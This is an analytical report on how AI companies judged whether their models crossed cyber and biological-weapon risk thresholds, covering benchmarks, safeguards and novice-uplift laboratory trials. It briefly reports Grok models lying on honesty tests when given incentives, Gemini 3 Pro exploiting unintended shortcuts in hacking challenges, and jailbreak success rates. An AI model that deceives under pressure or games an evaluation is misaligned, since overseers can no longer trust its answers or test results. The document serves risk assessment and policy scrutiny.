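OpenAI and Anthropic both added protections because they were unsure whether their models had crossed a threshold, but only Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard in such cases. OpenAI's advisory group weighs all the evidence and can decide that a model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI's framework does not require uncertain cases to be treated as High, so its precaution was voluntary. Under Anthropic's rule, o3 would probably have needed the stronger safeguards in April, since a model on the cusp is not far below the threshold.

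OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" leaves about as much room for judgement as Anthropic's "significantly assist". Anthropic's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI had moved to a list of subjects for further research. But Anthropic gave readers more to check, because it published cut-offs for its main tests and explained how Opus 4 compared with them.

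The security requirements differ in a similar way. Both companies require stronger protection of the model weights at this level, and OpenAI's framework requires it during development as well as at release. Anthropic said which attackers its ASL-3 controls should stop. In its account of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI listed types of controls but didn't say what kind of attacker they should stop, so outsiders have no stated standard for judging a breach.

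## What did Google DeepMind do when its early warnings were triggered?

Google DeepMind sets a warning level below each of its danger thresholds, the critical capability levels (CCLs). Anthropic and OpenAI had also prepared safeguards early, but Google DeepMind made the early stage a formal part of its framework. A Gemini model first reached the warning level for cyber-attacks in the first half of 2025, and another reached the one for CBRN weapons that August. In the verdicts described below, the latest of which is for Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, Google never declared that a model had reached a CCL in either field.

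### What an alert obliges the company to do

Google DeepMind regularly runs early-warning evaluations on its most powerful models. For each CCL, it sets an alert threshold, a result indicating that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests.

In version 2.0 of its framework, which applied to the Gemini 2.5 models, Google DeepMind promised to respond to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the CCL, analysing the risk and drawing up a response plan for its internal councils to approve. Most plans would include safeguards. The plan may consist of extra testing if the model is still far from the CCL, and it may put release or further development on hold if the available safeguards are inadequate.

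If the assessment shows that the model has reached the CCL, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. A governance body must accept the case before general release. The company also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, which for biology and cyber was the second of five levels on a scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation. If a model that has reached a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform the authorities.

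Google DeepMind must therefore investigate and plan when a model sets off an alert, but it must justify the release with a safety case only if the model reaches a CCL. The April 2026 version keeps this structure but also lets Google DeepMind respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, provided the model remains far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable.

### The first cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card Google published late, was the first model to set off an alert. The alert was for the CCL called Cyber Uplift Level 1, which at the time described a model that helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cut their overall cost at least tenfold compared with using the AI tools of 2024.

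Cutting the cost of an attack tenfold is a demanding standard. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $400,000 is spent finding a way into the target's network. A model that did this part for nothing would cut the total by 40%. To meet the standard, it would have to save $900,000, which means helping with nearly every phase of the attack.

Google tests for this with a "key skills" benchmark, a set of challenges in which the model must break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The challenges cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hardest challenges, which are designed for experienced professionals. The company concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL, but deployed safeguards and began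 testing more often.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the CBRN alert

On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which works through several hypotheses in parallel. It set off the cyber alert again and was the first Gemini model to set off the CBRN alert. At the time, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific procedures and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

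Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported. It also gave more detailed answers to open-ended questions, though it did not consistently get through all the steps that would hold an attacker back. Eight experts from Google and seven from outside worked through specific attack scenarios to estimate how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they judged that Deep Think would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

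Those expert judgements and the model's general capabilities were the main reasons for the alert. Google recorded its verdict on the CCL as "More evaluation needed". Independent testers had found that the model sometimes made errors that only an expert would notice, which would limit its value to a novice.

Google added safeguards before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). It blocked dangerous responses and limited how many requests a user could make. An automated system flagged suspicious conversations for human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, and Google could disable the accounts of people who misused the model. Security for the model's weights already matched the recommended RAND level. Google also wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before the launch. In effect, Google did what a CCL requires, although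 the model had officially reached only the alert threshold.

Google's response was much like Anthropic's and OpenAI's in the preceding months, but Google published less of its reasoning. It withheld its threat models to prevent misuse. It also did not publish the experts' estimates or a numerical alert threshold for CBRN, whereas Anthropic had published cut-offs for its main tests.

In cyber, Google reported that Deep Think solved four of the 12 hardest key-skills challenges and three of 13 hard challenges from Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals. Google concluded that the model was below the CCL because it still struggled with the tasks that most resemble real attacks.

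### From threat model to verdict: Gemini 3 Pro in cyber

The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro shows most clearly how Google reaches such a verdict. Google began with more than ten of the highest-impact cyber-attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final damage. One or two specialists then estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

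Google drew on this work to interpret its test results against the CCL. By then, Google DeepMind had reworded the threshold, replacing the tenfold saving with enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Google next tested Gemini 3 Pro on the 12 hardest key-skills challenges, and the model solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google's specialists thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcut, so the company counted both. This result put the model above the alert threshold, although Google did not say what score triggers the alert.

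The jump from earlier models is partly due to the testing method. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro more attempts and better tools.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest key-skills challenges solved | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Attempts at each | 50 | 75 |
| Web search tool | No | Yes |
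| Simulated end-to-end attacks completed | None reported | 0 of 13 |
| Verdict | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Alert reached, CCL not reached |

A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten tries, but a 53% chance in 75. Testing models with repeated attempts is still a sensible precaution, because a real attacker can also try again.

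Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had commissioned harder ones from the same contractor. Each of the 13 new challenges simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to survey a network, exploit a weakness, map what lies behind it and exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Outside testers also found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones. Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL.

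The company kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution. It used filters and further training to stop the model from giving concrete help with attacks, while allowing it to explain known vulnerabilities and answer questions about defence.

The score of zero is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a sophisticated attack alone, but it is weaker evidence about the CCL, which concerns uplift to human attackers. A skilled person could take over wherever the model got stuck and might still save a lot of time and money. Google had acknowledged a similar problem in August: one of its older test suites could not rule out the uplift threshold because a model might help people with phases of an attack that the suite did not cover. The new challenges cover more kinds of attack, but they still test the model without a human partner. Google had built its threat model around attackers'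 costs, yet it did not publish an estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro would reduce them.

### The CBRN alert goes quiet

In the same report, Google wrote that it had initially been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN threshold, but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". The report did not include the analysis.

Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert, mainly because its answers, though accurate, were rarely new or detailed enough to help an attacker with few or moderate resources. The model scored significantly higher than earlier models on a set of laboratory questions but showed no significant change on virology troubleshooting. Expert testers found little benefit beyond saving time. Outside testers reported that the model could speed up work for technically trained people but gave others minimal help and sometimes hindered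 them. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial, run by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These findings support the conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL, but they do not fully explain why it set off no alert when the older Deep Think had. Google attributed the difference to its updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may be right, since Deep Think's alert had rested heavily on technical knowledge, which is not enough on its own to build a weapon. But Google did not report how Deep Think would have done under the new method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the method. Google still kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro.

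### Gemini 4 Argon and restricted access

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model in the series, also reached the cyber alert threshold, and Google again concluded that the model was below the CCL. The next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, brought a larger change.

On 30 September 2026, Google released Argon only to members of its Fairwind programme, which Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* describes as a scheme for governments and trusted partners that need Google's strongest cyber capabilities. Argon can find, verify and repair software vulnerabilities on its own, and it tied with two rivals for first place on CWE-bench, a cybersecurity leaderboard.

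According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, Google restricted access because it feared that bad actors could use these abilities. In the statement the newspaper quotes, Google was less direct, saying that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models and would use early testers' feedback to improve its guardrails. It planned to give access next to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan.

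Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It assesses CBRN and cyber separately and includes tests of how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. In the report's summary, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber CCL or, for biological information, the CBRN CCL. "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards, which include classifiers that screen conversations, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and action against abusive accounts.

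The wording about Argon is hard to interpret. In November 2025, Google had defined a category for uncertain cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and said it would add safeguards to any model in it. Read literally, the sentence about Argon makes a weaker claim than that, because a model approaching a level has not reached it. Yet Zvi understood the summary to mean that the model had potentially crossed important thresholds. On either reading, Google did not declare that Argon had reached a CCL, although it treated the model as more dangerous than its predecessors.

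### What the extra stage is worth

Google used the early-warning stage well in the summer of 2025. It added safeguards to Deep Think before it knew whether the model had reached the CBRN threshold. In cyber, it had harder tests ready by the time Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all of the old ones. A developer that waits until a model reaches the threshold may start this work too late.

Four Gemini models in a row set off the cyber alert, but Google did not find that any of them had reached the CCL. Google may simply have set the alert cautiously, which would fit Gemini 3 Pro's failure on all 13 simulated attacks. Or it may be demanding more evidence each time a model passes the existing tests. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, because Google has not said what result on the new challenges would count as reaching the CCL. Google can also update the alert threshold, which makes it even harder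 to tell. Raising the threshold would make the next alert more informative but remove a public sign that Google's models are getting close to the CCL.

Zvi also criticizes the broader trend towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then decides what they add up to. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. The three leading developers' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he objects that none of them will commit to anything.

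Users may notice little difference between a model that triggers an early warning and one that reaches a critical capability level (CCL), because Google applies safeguards in both cases, but the company has more to justify when a model reaches a CCL. It wrote a safety case for Deep Think while it was still undecided whether the model had reached one. For Gemini 3 Pro, it described its safeguards but mentioned no safety case, which its framework did not require because it had judged the model to be below every CCL. Google could make its next cyber verdict easier to check by announcing, before testing, how many of the 13 simulated attacks a model would have to complete to reach the threshold.

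## How did xAI, Meta and other developers judge their own models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test what a model can do without its safeguards and use the result to decide which safeguards it needs. xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models, instead set a limit on how often the finished product may answer dangerous questions. Meta asks whether a catastrophe would depend on its model in particular. The same model could pass one of these tests and fail another.

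### A limit on answers

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that listed public benchmarks with an example maximum score for each. The example for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and the best language model of the time scored 35.4%. If limits like these applied to a model's underlying ability, they would have ruled out models already on the market. They make more sense as limits on the answers Grok gives with its safeguards on. xAI wrote in the draft that safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits.

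The finished framework followed in August. In it, xAI (2025) dropped the benchmark limits for biology and set two conditions for deployment:

- The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, taken from a private set that xAI developed with SecureBio.
- It must lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a public honesty benchmark.

MASK gives a model an incentive to lie, then separately tests what it believes. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model otherwise states consistently. xAI used the test because it thinks deceptive models may be harder to control. The limit is generous, since a model that lied on 49% of questions would pass.

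Numbers like these avoid arguments over words such as "significantly", but xAI's limit doesn't account for how useful the answers are. Suppose one model answers 4% of restricted queries, and 80% of those answers would help an attacker. Another answers 6%, but only 20% would help. Out of 1,000 queries, the first model gives 32 useful answers and the second gives 12, yet only the first meets xAI's limit.

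An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give about even odds of at least one answer. The true odds could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and the same filter may catch every version of a question. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not specify whether its limit applies when users try jailbreaks.

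xAI set no numerical limit for cyber-attacks. It relied on the model's ordinary refusals because outside testers had found its models weaker than human professionals at attacks that combine many exploits. METR also found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, no schedule for tests, and no commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities when testing it.

### What xAI found in Grok 4

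xAI published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on the same day as the framework. It had released the model in July without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

xAI tested Grok 4's biology capabilities with its safeguards removed. The model scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) through xAI's API and 71% in the consumer version. Experts scored 22.1%, but the scores are not directly comparable because Grok answered only the text questions and the full test includes images. Grok also found 44% to 47% of the errors in a set of laboratory protocols, where experts average 38.4%. xAI concluded that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines" and added filters against biological and chemical weapons to all its products.

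With the safeguards on, xAI sent the model thousands of criminal requests in six languages. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of them, even when xAI added jailbreaks. It refused less reliably when it had tools, answering 14% of the harmful requests in a test of whether models will carry out malicious tasks. xAI judged that with these safeguards Grok 4 presented a "low risk" of both misuse and loss of control.

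Developers need to test their models both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what someone could get by stealing the weights or finding a good jailbreak, and how strong the protections have to be. Tests with safeguards show what an ordinary user can get today. A company that relies only on tests with safeguards could call a very dangerous model safe because it refuses the test questions. xAI published results from both, but its conditions for release did not depend on the model's ability in biology, so unlike Anthropic and OpenAI it did not have to judge whether the model would help novices.

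xAI did not report whether Grok 4 met its main condition. The requests in the refusal test covered crime in general, and the model card gives no result for the restricted biology and chemistry queries. Grok 4 did meet the honesty condition, with a dishonesty rate of 43%. For Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, xAI excused the MASK result on the grounds that few people would use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the condition has no exception for how people use a model.

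Another post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compares the biology safeguards of four developers. It finds decent evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's were fairly robust, but notes that xAI didn't explain what its filters were or how well they worked. This matters more for xAI than for the others because its verdict on Grok 4 depended on those safeguards.

### Newer models and a framework without numbers

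xAI (2025) kept both conditions when it revised its framework in December to comply with California's new law. They therefore still applied in April 2026, when it published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Without safeguards, Grok 4.20 scored 54% on the VCT, about the same as Grok 4 in the new comparison. xAI wrote that its filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge, but again gave no rate to compare with the limit of one in 20.

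xAI's verdict was that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. In cyber, it reasoned that the model did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and so did not substantially increase the risk. Both arguments compare the model with others and not with a fixed level of danger. If every developer reasoned this way, all of them could follow each other upwards without anyone reporting a substantial increase.

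The version of the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither numerical condition. xAI now decides whether a risk is acceptable by reviewing "risk tiers" for each type of danger, adding safety margins and making an overall judgement (xAI, 2026). The framework does not define these tiers.

Six weeks later, xAI, by then also trading as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the model scored "below the FAIF safety thresholds" (FAIF is xAI's abbreviation for the framework) on tests of dual-use biological and chemical knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. This time xAI judged the model without its safeguards, which is more informative. But Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the VCT, three times the experts' average and more than four times the example limit in the first draft. xAI may have internal thresholds that it has not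 published, but nobody outside the company can check the claim without them.

xAI took the scores to mean that Grok 4.6 would give limited practical help to "an already-trained actor". This leaves open how much it would help a novice. Novices might gain more because they know less, or they might gain less because they cannot put the advice into practice.

| | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
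|---|---|---|---|
| VCT score without safeguards | 60% and 71%, text questions only | 54% | 67.4% |
| Restricted queries answered | Limit of 1 in 20, no result given | Limit of 1 in 20, no result given | No numerical limit in the framework |
| Dishonesty rate | 43% on MASK | 27% on a modified MASK | 1.9% on a regraded MASK |
| Verdict | Low risk with safeguards | With safeguards, not significantly riskier than earlier models | Below xAI's thresholds without safeguards |

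The fall in dishonesty is partly a change in measurement, because the newest version of the test no longer counts obvious role-play as lying.

The results with safeguards were mostly good. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in its internal biology and chemistry suites. Standard jailbreaks worked 0.04% of the time, but attacks from a public set worked 3.9% of the time, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. On a refusal benchmark from the company LatchBio, xAI says Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine biological work.

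xAI concluded that Grok 4.6's cyber abilities had improved mainly in defence. Its figures support this: the model scored nine percentage points higher than Grok 4.5 on a test of repairing insecure code, but only about five points higher on one test of exploiting known vulnerabilities and about one point higher on another. Despite these small gains, Grok 4.6's attack abilities were still high on one of the two exploitation tests, where it scored 79.7%, within four points of the best model in the comparison.

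### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the steps that could lead to them. In the passages of its 2025 framework that METR reproduces, one such outcome is the spread of known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skills. One scenario that could lead to this is a small group of such people consistently carrying out complex laboratory procedures.

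Meta's framework covers cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the automation of AI research. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's scenarios in these areas. Meta promises to stop development if it cannot reduce that risk. The high and moderate thresholds depend on uplift, meaning how much the model would help someone carry out a scenario.

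The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold depend on what other companies have released. Suppose two developers release equally capable models in the same week, and either model would let a group of novices build a weapon. Each developer can say that attackers could use the other's model, so on a strict reading neither model uniquely enables the attack, even though the attackers need one of them.

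The argument for such a test is reasonable. If attackers already have an equally good tool, withholding another protects few people and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. But this assumes the alternative will stay available, and a rival may withdraw its model or improve its safeguards. The test also lets risk rise gradually, as each new model is compared with those already released. Meta's high threshold could catch some of these cases because it is based on uplift, but Meta promises to stop development only at the critical threshold.

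In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Delaying a model is a real sacrifice, and few developers have made it. But outsiders cannot tell from the delay alone which threshold, if any, the model had reached.

### Microsoft, Amazon and companies without a framework

Microsoft sorts models into four levels of risk. For CBRN weapons, a model is at the high level if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a scientific or technical education who wants to make a known weapon. This is close to Anthropic's threshold. A model is at the low level if it does not respond to questions about CBRN attacks or gives only public information. Read literally, the low-level definition could include a very capable model simply because it refuses to answer. But according to METR, Microsoft commits to bringing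 out a model's full capabilities during testing, so its testers should not stop at a refusal.

Amazon sets a different burden of proof. It promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical capability threshold, so inconclusive results like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 would not have required them.

In December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks. None were Chinese, so the count excludes DeepSeek and Alibaba. They might still test for these dangers internally, but the count includes no public threshold for judging their models. Some companies outside China also lacked published frameworks. By then, twenty companies had made the promise that began at the Seoul summit, so at least eight of them had not published a framework by METR's count.

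### Biology verdicts under different thresholds

Four developers judged the biology risks of their own leading models between May and August 2025. The three that based their thresholds on a model's abilities all reported doubt, while xAI, which based its threshold on the answers users receive, reported a low risk. The type of threshold cannot fully explain this difference, because the models also differed and each company had different things to gain or lose from its verdict.

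| Developer | Kind of threshold | Verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help people with basic technical training | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached it | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Ability to help novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, without definitive evidence | July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to help attackers with few resources, with an alert threshold below it | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert and needed more evaluation; Google later concluded that it was below the CCL | August and November 2025 |
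| xAI | Share of restricted queries answered with safeguards on | Grok 4 posed a low risk; no result for the threshold itself | August 2025 |
| xAI | Ability without safeguards, at a level that the framework does not state | Grok 4.6 was below the threshold | August 2026 |

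## Did later evidence show that the biology thresholds had been reached?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added biology safeguards in the summer of 2025 without knowing whether their models could help a novice make a weapon. That summer Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was running a laboratory study of part of that question, and it published the results in February 2026.

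### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 76 of them ordinary internet resources. The other 77 also had the leading large language models (LLMs) of the day, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all without safety classifiers. Each participant could use the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

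Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of the three middle tasks as the main outcome. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

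Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed this core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant on any single task either, although the LLM group did better on four of the five. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

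### What the trial can exclude

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a rough calculation, 13 of the 77 people with LLMs would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

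The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6%, or raised it to about 17%. A fivefold increase is very hard to reconcile with the result, because about 25 people in the LLM group would then have finished.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This estimate uses far more of the data than an analysis of the nine completed sequences. But the team turned to it only after low completion rates had weakened the planned analysis, so it's better treated as a good guess than as a confirmed finding.

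That interval, whose upper end is just below 2.8, can't be compared with the uplift of 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its planning trial of Opus 4, because Anthropic's figure applied to scores for written plans. None of the three companies had published the laboratory uplift that would count as reaching its threshold.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they had at most 156 hours, whereas Anthropic's threshold allowed for attackers with funding and up to a year. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

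### The Virology Capabilities Test

Results from written tests had been much more worrying. The best known of these tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the 322-question test of laboratory troubleshooting that xAI used for Grok. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the newest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, while expert virologists averaged 22%. The leading model had already outperformed 94% of them in 2025.

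The scoring makes this gap look larger than the underlying difference in knowledge. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out every true one. If a question has six statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly will get about 22% of questions right, and someone who judges 91% correctly will get about 57%. These scores are close to those of the experts and the newest models, respectively. The models still did better, but the experts may have known far more than a score of 22% suggests.

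A model's high score when working alone doesn't show that a novice can use it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could, with 57 people and eight sets of computer-based tasks, some allowing up to 13 hours. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, so those results come from a small group.

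The novices also did not make full use of the models. With an LLM's help, they scored 28% on the VCT, slightly above the experts but far below the newest models working alone.

Participants in Zhang's and Hong's studies used models of much the same generation. Zhang's study found a fourfold gain in accuracy, while Hong's found no significant gain in completed laboratory tasks. The uncertainty intervals for the two estimates do not overlap, although the studies measured different outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that LLMs may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

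### From a good answer to a finished task

Part of the gap comes from what the VCT leaves out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one new model's results, acknowledges that the test does not directly assess whether anyone could carry out the work or would do it better with the model's help. The test also uses questions written by experts, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

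Laboratory work is also messier than a test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, warns that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because videos show how to do something.

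Many experts would attribute the gap to tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. But more than half of the novices without an LLM succeeded at cell culture, which Hong's team had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak and their colleagues argue that a lack of lab experience is weak protection against misuse, since the simplest kinds need only basic skills.

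Wrong advice was another obstacle. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presented a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose materials and a method at the computer.

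The original trial recorded 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate at the bench of 21%. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a method that could work, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

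If all 60 people who requested any materials had received good advice and then succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring, because a new model can provide better advice even though it can't provide practice at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

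Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues still write about such studies as something for the future. OpenAI's November benchmark measures how AI agents interpret data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, without a novice doing the work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another new OpenAI test, but in it the model carries out laboratory work in simulation.

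### Anthropic's 2026 verdict on known weapons

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons, CB-1, concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, as did the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions and went to a few trusted partners. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say "with full confidence" whether the model passed CB-1, but treated it as if it had. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the VCT. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and stayed below the lowest level of concern on a third automated test.

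These tests lent only "some support" to the decision. Anthropic gave more weight to expert red-teaming and to the model's general strength compared with earlier models it had been unable to clear. It would classify such a model as CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The participants in the new human trials had PhDs, so the trials did not test beginners, the group CB-1 concerns.

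Anthropic also says it may examine whether a model has crossed a threshold in less detail if the necessary safeguards are already in place. Its wording has still become firmer. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In its September summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Read literally, the September wording is a finding rather than a precaution. It isn't evidence about 2025, though, because Mythos 5.1 is much stronger than Opus 4. Even in June 2026, Anthropic described the help that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 would give to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons as "limited", with some uncertainty.

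### The closer call on novel weapons

A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considers this wording strictly harder to meet than the previous one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but was "near the border".

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting a crop against disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using LLMs, and all six pairs could use Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist produced better work than every pair with one. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that independent graders estimated would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

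This result is striking, but it comes from only six pairs. If all the pairs had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. There was also no group working without the model, so the time saved was estimated by the graders rather than measured.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, mostly because of weaknesses in the model's judgement. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate exercise on catastrophic attacks, none of the five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic still added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted users access to the restricted abilities.

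Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside review by MCNAIR found that the decision depended mostly on the model's failures of judgement and ideation in exercises run by people. Automated tests would be easier to repeat, but people are probably better at noticing those failures. However, the decision could change with a different panel of experts, or with users who are better at getting results from the model.

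### Was the 2025 precaution early?

The models of mid-2025 probably did not make novices dramatically better at laboratory work. The published evidence is not enough to determine whether the models "significantly" assisted novices, because a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task may or may not count as significant, and the trial could not confirm even a gain of that size. If the thresholds are read as requiring a large increase in completed laboratory work, it is fair to conclude that the declarations came early.

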